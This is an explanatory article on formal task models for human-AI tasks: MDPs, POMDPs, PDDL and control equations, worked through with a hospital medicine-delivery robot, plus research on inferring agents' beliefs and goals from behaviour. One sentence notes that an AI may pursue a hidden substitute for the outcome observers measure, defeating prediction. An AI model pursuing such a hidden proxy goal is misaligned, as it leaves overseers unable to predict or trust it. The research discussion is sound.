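# Choosing a formal representation of human-AI tasks

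## What a task model is

A task model is a mathematical description of a task from the point of view of the agent that carries it out. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a scheduling program, or a nurse. The model describes the agent's goal, the current situation, and how that situation changes, either by itself or because the agent acts. Engineers build task models so that a machine can work out what to do. Researchers who study people and machines working together also use them to describe what a person thinks a machine is trying to do, since the same mathematics can represent both a robot's goal and a person's mistaken idea of it.

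*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) defines a task model as any mathematical model that encodes, among other things, an entity's beliefs about the objectives of the task, the state of the world, and how the world may change on its own or after an action. The definition had to be this broad because the paper surveys work on explanation, teaching, teamwork and debugging that had little common vocabulary. It organizes all of this work around six such models, including the human's model of the AI.

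### The parts, in one small task

A hospital robot must bring medicine from a store to a nurse. It can go by a corridor or by a lift. Each attempt at the corridor takes 2 minutes, and the corridor is passable with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier attempts. If it isn't passable, the robot is back at the store when the 2 minutes are up. The lift takes 3 minutes and always works. Both routes end with a smooth 2-metre approach to the nurse.

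The state is everything about the situation that the model tracks at one moment. For most of this trip, it only needs to include where the robot is and whether it has the medicine. In the last 2 metres, it has to include the remaining distance and the speed. A model always leaves a lot out. *Designing Agents*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a delivery robot whose model includes rooms, corridors and doors but not wheel slippage, parcel weights or the political situation in Canada. They judge a model by whether it is useful, so it can leave out steering angles until the robot gets stuck on a corner and they start to matter.

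Actions are what the agent can do: take the corridor, take the lift, or, near the nurse, drive the motors harder or more gently. The dynamics describe how the state changes. The definition allows for changes the agent causes, such as the robot moving, and changes it doesn't, such as the nurse walking off to another bed. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) gives almost the same list from an engineering perspective. It identifies four components in the models that robot planning systems use: the state, the effect of each robot skill on it, the task, and "whether and how" the model covers changes from outside. Whether a model covers outside changes matters in a human-AI task because a person often causes them.

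A model can include uncertainty about the state or about the dynamics. The corridor's 0.5 could describe the state (the corridor is already open or blocked for the day, and the robot does not know which) or the dynamics (each attempt is a new coin toss). The robot should act differently in the two cases, because a second attempt wastes 2 minutes if the corridor is blocked for the day. In the medicine task, the 0.5 describes the dynamics.

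The objective is the part of the model that ranks outcomes or behaviours. Wertheim and Brafman distinguish tasks with a goal, a property that the final situation should have, from tasks with a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize over the whole run. For example, "the nurse has the medicine" is a goal, while a penalty for every minute until then is a negative reward.

The agent derives a decision from these parts. Zahedi and colleagues leave the decision's type open. It may be a single label, as in a classification task, or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. A model can allow several valid decisions and rank them, and a decision is optimal if the model ranks no other above it. Both routes to the nurse are valid, and which is optimal depends on the objective, even when the beliefs about the building are the same. If the objective is the shortest average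 trip, the lift is optimal, because the corridor takes two attempts, or 4 minutes, on average. If the medicine is useless after two and a half minutes, the corridor is optimal, because it is the only route that might be fast enough.

### Three formalisms

A formalism is a mathematical language for writing task models. Zahedi and colleagues name three options: Markov decision processes, systems of differential equations, and symbolic models such as PDDL.

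A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state and the reward or cost of the step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so it doesn't matter how the robot reached its present state. In the robot's task, the cost is time. From the store, the corridor takes 2 minutes and is equally likely to lead on towards the nurse or back to the store, while the lift takes 3 minutes and always leads on. The solution to an MDP is a policy. An MDP assumes that the agent can always see the state, whereas in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent infers the state from observations. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) uses an MDP for household tasks that a robot shares with a person. Some of the actions in the MDP are the person's, and the model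 of what the person will do comes from simulations with added noise.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, dates from the 1998 International Planning Competition. It describes a situation by facts that are true or false, such as "the robot is at the store", and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. One file, the domain, holds what all deliveries have in common. A second, the problem, lists the objects, starting facts and goal of one delivery. The solution is a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In classical planning every action has exactly one outcome, so the model cannot represent the corridor's 0.5 probability. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) adds some randomness outside the PDDL models by drawing the starting facts and the goal at random, then using an ordinary planner to find the plan. It has one PDDL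 model for the robot's own beliefs and goals and another for what the robot thinks a human believes them to be. People no longer need to write PDDL files by hand, and *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys the use of language models to produce them from plain descriptions.

Differential equations suit the last 2 metres. The state is now a set of continuously changing numbers, here distance and speed, and the equations give their rate of change from their present values and what the motors do. The objective is usually to minimise a penalty that builds up over time, for instance for being far from the target and for using force. The solution is again a policy, but it sets a force for every distance and speed instead of picking from a short list. *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts* (2025) simulates a robot that helps a person's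 arm reach a target, as it might in rehabilitation. The state is the distance of the robot's hand from the target and the hand's velocity. Both the robot and the person push, and the robot does not know in advance how the person will push. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) likewise gives the human and the robot each an input and a measure of performance. Discrete choices, such as between a corridor and a lift, fit awkwardly into these equations.

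### Whether the form matters

After naming the options, Zahedi and colleagues call the exact form of the models "irrelevant" for the purposes of their paper. They require only that an agent can use its model to derive the decisions it needs, whether its own or those it expects of someone else. This is reasonable for a survey. Sorting studies by whose beliefs inform whose requires no calculation, so a survey can include a study built on an MDP alongside one built on PDDL.

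This generality is harder to keep once someone has to calculate. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) repeats the definition almost unchanged and in theory allows any decision-making model, but settles on STRIPS, an early planning notation on which PDDL builds, to give a technical account. Its treatment of trust uses the cost of a plan, and it ties what a person knows about an agent's competence to one part of the STRIPS model and what the person knows about the agent's purpose to another. A formalism without those parts would need a different account.

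Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, also work in STRIPS but hold that their ideas apply to any of the popular planning representations. The ideas may well carry over, but the formulas need changing when the cost of an action is uncertain. The book defines the cost of a plan as the sum of the costs of its actions, and calls a plan optimal if no valid plan costs less. A trip by the corridor takes 2 minutes half the time and longer the other half, so it has no single cost. Someone must first choose whether to judge plans by their average cost, their worst case or their chance of meeting a deadline.

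Form also matters when a person has to read the model or something made from it. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) grant that an AI system may use any internal representation. But they argue that it should be able to give explanations and take advice in symbols people already understand, because exchanging raw images or motion trajectories puts an intolerable load on people in tasks with many steps. They say models close to everyday thinking about action and change would be suitable, such as STRIPS and PDDL. This is a position paper, illustrated with examples from their own group's systems. It makes a good case for readable symbols but a much weaker one for choosing PDDL over, say, an MDP whose states have plain names.

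"Irrelevant", then, holds for some purposes and fails for others. For which purposes does the form matter?

### Three tests

One can test a formalism on a given task by asking whether a modeller can state the task in it, how long the description is, and whether the agent can compute a decision from it. McCarthy and Hayes (1971) asked similar questions in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 1969. They asked whether the world could have the form that a representation gives it, whether one can use the representation in practice to express the facts one has, and whether it can express the reasoning that solves the problem. According to *Designing Agents*, a representation should be rich enough for the task, close to a natural statement of it, efficient to compute with, and possible to acquire from people, data and past experience.

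To state a task formally, we need to know the facts about it as well as have a way to represent them. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of a gas. Physicists derive its laws by treating it as many moving particles, but nobody measures the position and velocity of even one molecule, and practical knowledge of a gas comes as pressure and temperature. People are a harder case. McCarthy and Hayes write that we never know a person well enough to list that person's internal states. An MDP of the medicine task could easily include the probability that the nurse moves away in the next minute, but somebody would still have to supply the number. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a survey that covers planners built on PDDL, MDPs and POMDPs, identifies the weak point of MDPs as their reliance on precise models of humans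 and environments, which are hard to get in the real world.

Length matters because two descriptions of the same task can differ greatly in length. Geffner (2021), in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, notes that a classical planning description grows only polynomially with the number of variables, while the number of states it represents grows exponentially. Twenty doors on a ward, each open or shut, take twenty facts to describe but have 1,048,576 combinations. A table with a row for each combination would be correct but too long for a person to read, and with enough doors it would not fit in a computer's memory. Geffner adds that a compact description exposes structure that a planner can exploit, and that people can reuse most of the description for similar tasks.

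This comparison needs care because an MDP is a mathematical object, while PDDL is a language for writing such objects down. An MDP can also be short if it is written in a compact language such as RDDL, which describes the effect of actions variable by variable. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2011) includes length in its definition of expressive power. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can concisely express the other's planning domains and the plans that solve them. By this definition, a translation that keeps every fact but makes every plan far longer does not show that the new formalism is as expressive as the original.

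Of these demands, only computing a decision comes from Zahedi and colleagues themselves. Their phrase "can derive" covers even a decision that follows from the model in principle but takes longer to find than the nurse can wait. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argue that correct reasoning becomes much harder as a language becomes more expressive, so a model that does better on the first test tends to do worse on this one. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in the workshop version of their survey, note that a human and an AI with the same model may still decide differently, because people's reasoning is limited.

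Robot builders often give up expressive power for speed. Wertheim and Brafman describe systems that plan as if every action had one certain outcome, and plan again whenever an observation contradicts the plan. Such planning is simpler and faster, but it never weighs one possible outcome against another. In the medicine task, a planner that models the corridor as open sends the robot that way because it takes 2 minutes instead of 3. If the corridor is blocked, the robot returns to the store and plans again. Unless the system is set up to change its model after the failure, it will choose the same corridor again.

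## Whose beliefs and goals the model describes, and what behaviour can show of them

A robot whose planner treats a corridor as open will go back to it even after finding it blocked. People would naturally say that the robot believes the corridor is open. They might mean that an engineer wrote this into the robot's model, that something inside the running robot functions as that belief, or only that the robot behaves as if it had the belief. Claims about the robot's goal are ambiguous in the same way. Each meaning needs its own evidence, and a task model can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

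### Written in, at work inside, or ascribed

A belief that a designer wrote in is the easiest to check, because someone can open the file and find a corridor action with a single outcome, or a probability of 0.5. They should also check that the robot uses the number. If the robot minimises average time, changing 0.5 to 0.9 should move it from the lift to the corridor, which would then take about 2.2 minutes on average instead of 4. If the route stays the same, the file shows what the engineer believed about the building but little about the robot.

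A trained neural network comes with no such file. To show that something inside it plays the role of a belief, researchers look for a representation of the world in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Then they alter that representation and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Researchers often decide in advance which features to look for and train a second model, a probe, to find them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can make it unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the probe.

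Beliefs and goals can be ascribed to an agent from its behaviour alone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett on this and give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps people predict what bears might do as the climate changes. Fitting past behaviour is much weaker evidence for a description than predicting new behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that picks its actions at random, and such an agent need not have learned anything about its surroundings.

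The phrase "world model" does not distinguish between these claims. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. Saying that an agent "has a world model" may therefore describe its internal workings or only its behaviour.

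### What counts as a belief or a goal

Bellot and colleagues define an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model. This is a structural causal model, which computes each variable from other variables and unobserved random factors, and can be used to work out what would follow if someone forced a variable to a given value. An example of a belief would be "Taking the corridor gets the robot through in 2 minutes with probability 0.5". The goal is a utility variable in the same model, and the AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to that model. They say in a footnote that the internal model represents the AI's decision-making in a way that tracks its behaviour, whatever the AI's actual architecture, so the definition concerns beliefs ascribed to the AI.

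*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, makes a finer distinction, between a world-model and a belief. A world-model is a pair (p, T), where p gives the probability that each state of the world produces each observation, and T gives the probability of each next state after an action. A belief is a probability distribution over the current hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done. The belief changes as observations arrive, but the world-model stays fixed.

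In the medicine task, the 0.5 probability of getting through the corridor is part of the transition function T, so it stays at 0.5 after a failed attempt. If the corridor were instead either blocked or open all day, the 0.5 would be a belief about which it was, and one failed attempt would reduce the probability that it was open to zero. Zahedi and colleagues call both probabilities beliefs in their definition of a task model.

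Levine also gives two ways to write a goal. One is a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete course of events, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number. The other is a probability distribution over observations, high for those the agent would like to receive. The agent then acts so that the observations it expects are probable under that distribution. Adding up the logarithms of the desired probabilities turns the distribution into a utility function, but the conversion is incomplete because the second approach also rewards the agent for gaining information. A robot built that way might look into the corridor even when what it saw there couldn't change its route.

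### One choice, several explanations

Suppose an observer sees the robot take the corridor and knows nothing about its software. Let p now be the probability, in the robot's model, that an attempt at the corridor succeeds. If the robot keeps trying, the corridor takes 2/p minutes on average, which is less than the lift's 3 minutes only when p is above 2/3. The threshold is the same if the robot plans to try the corridor once and then take the lift. So the robot may want to minimise its expected time and believe that p is above 2/3. Or it may want to arrive within 2 minutes, in which case it would take the corridor for any p above zero, such as 0.5, because the lift is certain to be late.

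The observation rules out some combinations of belief and goal, such as believing p is 0.5 and wanting to minimise expected time, but it doesn't determine either one separately. Doubling every cost would also leave the choice unchanged, but that ambiguity is harmless here.

Changing the building can separate particular explanations, as in this comparison:

| Time by corridor and by lift | Wants least expected time, p = 0.8 | Wants to arrive within 2 minutes, p = 0.5 |
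|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 minutes | Corridor | Corridor |
| 2 and 2.2 minutes | Lift | Corridor |
| 1 and 1.5 minutes | Corridor | Lift |

An observer who already knows that the robot minimises expected time can work out p by speeding up the lift until the robot switches to it. If the robot switches when the lift takes 2.5 minutes, p is 0.8. But if the observer doesn't know the robot's goal, a robot that switches when the lift takes 2 minutes could be a time-minimiser certain that the corridor is open, or a robot with a 2-minute deadline and almost any p. To tell them apart, the observer would have to change something else, such as the time the corridor takes.

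The same problem arises with people. A patient who skips physiotherapy exercises may care little about delayed rewards, or may not value recovery much. In an MDP, the discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. A reward of 10 three steps away is worth 1.25 now with a factor of 0.5, about the same as a reward of 1.7 at the same delay with a factor of 0.9. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, reports that data from a single environment cannot distinguish a low discount factor from a small reward. Data from several environments can help, though choosing which environments to show a person is a hard search problem.

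Knowing an agent's goal, and that it has accurate beliefs about the effects of each action, may not be enough to predict what it will do next. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned that the first works for 40 per cent of its patients and the second for 60 per cent. Another drug then holds the patients' blood pressure at a set level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data perfectly, but they predict different success rates after this change. Under one model, the first treatment works for 20 per cent of patients and the second for 80 per cent. Under the other, the first works for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. An observer cannot know which model the AI has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

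The paper shows when an observer can still rule out some decisions. This is easier when the new condition was already common in the old data. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, they can't rule out any decisions from past behaviour. The same is true if the AI pursues a hidden substitute for the outcome the observer measured and nothing connects the two.

### When the planning may be faulty

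These examples assume that the agent chooses well by its own standards, which people often fail to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and ask what behaviour can still show about a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. They assume the observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer can't help.

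Any reward function is compatible with what the observer knows, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. For example, a robot that always chooses the corridor may want nothing and have a planner that outputs "corridor" whatever the reward. It may instead get a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Or it may get a penalty for what it does, with a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Sensible explanations can be reversed in the same way. If the behaviour fits a robot that wants a quick delivery and plans well, it also fits one that wants a slow delivery and plans as badly as possible.

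Scientists usually dismiss such explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that this doesn't help. The three absurd explanations need little more than a program for the policy, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing a sensible explanation only adds two minus signs. Both results require a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of human bias would need so much detail and long efforts to find a simple one have failed.

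The sign reversal is the more troubling result, since it doesn't depend on the conjecture and would make a helper work against the person. The ambiguity matters when a machine is meant to achieve the person's goals better than the person does, but not when it only predicts behaviour, because every compatible pair produces the same policy. If nothing is assumed about the planner, then whatever the machine does, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

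Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough to infer the rest from data.

Examining an agent's algorithm can also help identify its beliefs and goals. In one poker example, Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but her algorithm would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. Even this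 requires knowing what the variables in the algorithm represent, which is much harder in a brain than in a labelled program.

### Inferring a person's beliefs or discounting

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) expresses added assumptions as a formula. An observer gives each goal and starting state a prior probability, then multiplies it by the probability of each action the agent takes, given its belief and goal. The general formula covers both goals and beliefs, but the paper's own calculation assumes that the agent knows the environment perfectly, so the observer has to infer only the goal and the actual states. Such a method does not always distinguish between explanations. If the two corridor explanations start out equally likely, and both imply that the robot will certainly take the corridor, they are still equally likely after it does.

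Another approach is to fix the goal and infer the beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) observe people on training tasks with known rewards. They assume that a person's actions would be close to optimal if the world worked as the person thinks. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, calculated using the dynamics the person believes in. The algorithm searches for the dynamics that make the observed actions most likely. One training task isn't enough, because any behaviour would be consistent with a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules out this explanation.

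In simulation, the method could recover beliefs that the experimenters had given to simulated users. In one test, on a grid of 49 squares, they scrambled what the users thought the movement buttons did. In another, a simulated user steered a point as if inertia did not exist, and the method recovered that mistake. Knowing the rewards mattered. A variant of an earlier method that estimated rewards and dynamics together beat random guessing but did much worse than the method that was given the rewards.

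Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, at one of nine sites. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Their button presses would have made more sense in a slower game, so the assistant worked out where each press would have taken the craft in that slower game and chose the action that came closest to this in the real one. With assistance, players succeeded more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

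This shows that the inferred dynamics were useful, but it is less certain that the players believed them. The assisted craft moved 30 per cent slower on average, which might help anyone with ordinary reactions, and the study compared assistance only with no assistance. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much computation. The models were also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers for the dynamics in continuous tasks.

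*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite assumption about the dynamics. In its framework, Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning, the person understands how actions change the world and plans perfectly, but with a distorted discount factor or reward. Someone recovering from a shoulder injury might skip exercises because their discount factor is very low or because the exercises feel very unpleasant. An AI can temporarily raise the discount factor, for instance by asking the person to imagine the future vividly, or reduce the burden, for instance with a badge. The person's response then gives the AI evidence that unassisted behaviour would not.

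The AI models the person as a chain of states, each one step closer to the goal, with a choice at each step between doing the exercise and skipping it. It was tested only on simulated people, in 200 trials of 15 episodes. When the simulated person fit this model, the AI matched the best possible policy in fewer episodes than any alternative. The researchers then broke the model's assumptions one at a time. Under mild violations, the chain model beat the best alternative in 9 of 12 tests. With slight noise in the discount factor, for example, it scored −7.75 against −15.83, but with heavy noise the lead shrank to −20.70 against −21.19. It did worse than the best alternative, −21.18 against −15.62, when its estimate of the person's distance from the goal was slightly off.

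Nofshin and colleagues say that they have not verified the chain model psychologically, so these numbers are not evidence that patients discount in this way. They use the model to choose interventions, and they treat two models of a person as equivalent if both lead the AI to the same ones, even if the people the models describe would behave differently. A less realistic model can also be more useful. Psychologists describe human discounting as hyperbolic, a curve that an MDP's constant discount factor cannot produce. But in their simulations, an AI that assumed a constant factor learned better policies than one that used an approximation of the hyperbolic curve.

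### World models in general agents

Reddy and colleagues had to assume that people have a model of the dynamics before inferring it. Richens and colleagues prove that, for agents that can pursue many different goals, good performance alone shows that such a model is recoverable. Their environment is an MDP without rewards, with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and follows a deterministic policy. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

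The proof uses the agent's choices between bets to estimate probabilities. Suppose the robot can always return to the store, and someone asks it to try the corridor 50 times. It must first press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to getting through at most k times, and the right one to getting through more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome. If the true probability of getting through is 0.5, it presses right when k is 24 and left when k is 25. An observer can estimate the probability from where the robot switches, without looking inside it. Repeating this for each state, action and next state recovers all the dynamics.

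For a true transition probability P, the error in the estimate is at most the square root of 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)), where n is the number of steps in the goals and the agent is guaranteed at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent always achieves the best possible rate (δ = 0), the estimate is within 0.1 of P. If the agent is only guaranteed half that rate (δ = 0.5), the bound rises to about 0.14. A second theorem covers agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Even an optimal policy for such an agent gives no information about the transition probabilities.

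Richens and colleagues also tested agents that break the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the dynamics with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they only partly see. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, and the estimates are less accurate.

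This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the experimenter chooses the goals and assumes that the agent is competent at them, leaving only the dynamics unknown. Competence in the theorem means performing well in the real environment, so the method recovers the real dynamics rather than the agent's own view of them. Richens and colleagues show that it can recover the agent's view instead, but only by assuming that the agent has such a view and acts almost consistently with it.

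The theorem also does not establish what form the model takes inside the agent. The algorithm is designed to calculate a table of transition probabilities, using states and actions that the experimenter has listed. An agent that plans with symbolic rules and a neural network with no separate planner would give the same table if they made the same choices. Levine asks whose variables the recovered model uses, and whether two models that predict equally well must be translatable into each other. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows. Their result therefore gives no reason to think that an agent represents its task as an MDP, or to prefer an MDP over PDDL when describing it.

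## Writing the task as a Markov decision process

An engineer who writes a task as a Markov decision process has to separate the agent's beliefs from its goal, because the probabilities go in one part of the model and the rewards in another. It may not be possible to separate the two just by watching the agent.

An MDP has six parts, (S, A, P, R, γ, s₀). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action there. γ is the discount factor, and s₀ is the state in which the task starts. If the model leaves out the last 2 metres, the medicine task needs only two states, the store and the nurse:

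| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Corridor | Nurse | 0.5 | 2 |
| Store | Corridor | Store | 0.5 | 2 |
| Store | Lift | Nurse | 1 | 3 |
| Nurse | None, the trip is over | Nurse | 1 | 0 |

The robot starts at the store, and its reward is minus the number of minutes. Here γ is 1, so every minute counts the same.

The transition probabilities P and the initial state s₀ represent most of the agent's beliefs, and the reward function R represents its goal. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011; first published in 1999) describes the transition probabilities as the agent's "best information about what will happen if it takes a particular action". The choice of states reflects a further belief that nothing left out of them matters.

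The discount factor can express either a preference or a belief. A γ of 0.9 may express a preference for early rewards, or a belief that the robot has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down at each step. Boutilier and colleagues give both readings. The calculation is the same for both, so a reader has to ask the engineer which one they meant.

Keeping the parts separate makes it easier to find what went wrong. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) models an AI agent that manages investments and proposes separate checks on its beliefs, forecasts, actions and objective. An agent can forecast well but still make bad decisions, or it can make good decisions for an objective its owners do not share.

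### Finding the best route

A state's value is the total reward, or cost, that the agent can expect from there on. The Bellman equation, from 1957, defines the best possible value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, which first appeared in 1995, write it for costs:

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

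Here c(s, a) is the cost of the action and the sum runs over all next states s′. With rewards, the agent takes the maximum instead of the minimum.

A robot that always takes the corridor spends 2 minutes on each attempt and ends up back where it started half the time. Its expected time E satisfies E = 2 + 0.5E, so E is 4 minutes. The lift takes 3 minutes. Trying the corridor once and then taking the lift if that fails takes 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 minutes on average, so going straight to the lift is the fastest option. The Bellman equation gives the same answer. With V(nurse) = 0, it is V(store) = min(2 + 0.5 V(store), 3), which has the solution V(store) = 3.

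Value iteration, a common method for larger tasks, starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly. If the guess for the store is 0, the first round gives 2 minutes for the corridor and 3 for the lift, so the corridor looks better, because a guess of 0 means that being sent back to the store adds no time. The second round gives 3 minutes for each, and the third gives 3.5 for the corridor and 3 for the lift. Further rounds change nothing. A planner that stopped after one round would make the same mistake as one that models the corridor as open.

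All of this depends on the 0.5, which in a real hospital would be an estimate. A robust MDP replaces each probability with a range, and the planner prepares for the worst case within it. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which the probabilities may differ from step to step. Suppose the engineer knew only that an attempt at the corridor succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. At the midpoint, 0.75, the corridor takes 2.7 minutes on average and is faster than the lift. In the worst case, 0.6, it takes 3.3 minutes on average, so a robust planner would choose the lift.

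### How a deadline puts time into the state

With a deadline of 2 minutes, the lift is always late and the corridor succeeds with probability 0.5, so the robot should take the corridor. The two-state model cannot represent the reason for this choice.

The natural reward is 1 for arriving in time and 0 otherwise. A robot that gets through the corridor on its first attempt arrives at minute 2 and should receive 1, while one that gets through on its second attempt arrives at minute 4 and should receive 0. In both cases the robot was at the store, took the corridor and reached the nurse, so a reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state must be the same for both.

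State augmentation solves this problem by adding the relevant history to the state. "At the store, 0 minutes gone" and "at the store, 2 minutes gone" become different states, and a successful attempt earns the reward only if it starts from the first. The best action can now also depend on the time left. With 3 minutes left, the robot should take the lift, which is certain to arrive in time, but with 2 minutes left, it should take the corridor, the only route that might still be fast enough.

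Boutilier and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an office robot earns 3 for each step on which no coffee request is waiting and 1 for each step on which no mail is waiting. Handing over mail always works, but handing over coffee works only 30 per cent of the time. With two steps left, the robot should fetch the mail, because it has time for only one delivery, and the mail is worth 1 while the coffee is worth an expected 0.9. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee, because it has time to try handing it over twice.

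The condition behind all this is the Markov property, the rule that an MDP's next state depends only on the present state and action. For a fixed course of action, it reads:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Sₜ₋₁, …, S₀) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

The Markov property belongs to the model, not the hospital, as Boutilier and colleagues point out. If the next state depends on a fixed number of earlier states, a modeller can always build a larger model that has the property. A corridor that stays open or blocked all day breaks the property in the two-state model, because one failure then rules out success later that day. Adding "an attempt has failed today" to the state restores it. The deadline leaves the transitions unchanged but makes the reward depend on history, which can also be fixed by adding the relevant history to the state.

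Adding a clock to the state makes the model larger. With twenty locations and a clock that runs from 0 to 59 minutes, there are 1,200 states, and every action must also update the clock. A rule such as "no sample may wait more than 10 minutes" needs its own timer. Whether a reward can express a given preference is a separate question.

### When the robot cannot see the corridor

So far the robot has learned whether the corridor is passable only by trying it. Suppose now that the corridor is already either clear or blocked before each attempt, with probability 0.5 each, independently of earlier attempts. The robot can listen at the door once before choosing a route. Listening takes no time. The robot hears noise 80 per cent of the time if the corridor is blocked and 20 per cent of the time if it is clear.

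This makes the task a POMDP, which adds a set of observations and their probabilities to the MDP. The agent updates its belief b, the probability it gives to each state, after each action and observation. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, write T(o, s′ | s, a) for the probability of receiving observation o and moving to state s′. The new belief is:

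b′(s′) = Σ b(s) T(o, s′ | s, a) / (the same sum, added up over every possible s′)

Listening does not change the corridor, so the update is short. If the robot hears noise, its belief that the corridor is clear becomes (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. If it hears nothing, the belief becomes 0.8.

The robot should therefore take the lift after noise and the corridor after silence. It hears noise half the time, so its expected time V satisfies V = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.2V), which gives about 2.8 minutes. Listening saves an average of just over 13 seconds per trip compared with always taking the lift.

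The belief summarizes everything in the history that matters for the choice, as the clock does for deadlines. Dixon restates the standard theorem that some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many beliefs. If the robot could listen repeatedly, two noises in a row would lower its belief to about 0.06, and every longer sequence of sounds could produce another number.

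Updating the belief carefully does not make up for a poor choice of states. In Dixon's investment study, a hidden state labelled "Crisis" kept a high probability although the markets turned out fairly calm. Dixon suggests that the label had come to cover several kinds of uncertainty, such as recession fears and interest-rate swings. A "corridor blocked" state could have the same problem if it covered both a trolley that will move in a minute and a door locked for the night. The robot should wait for the trolley but not for the door, yet its belief would be the same in both cases.

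### Describing states by variables

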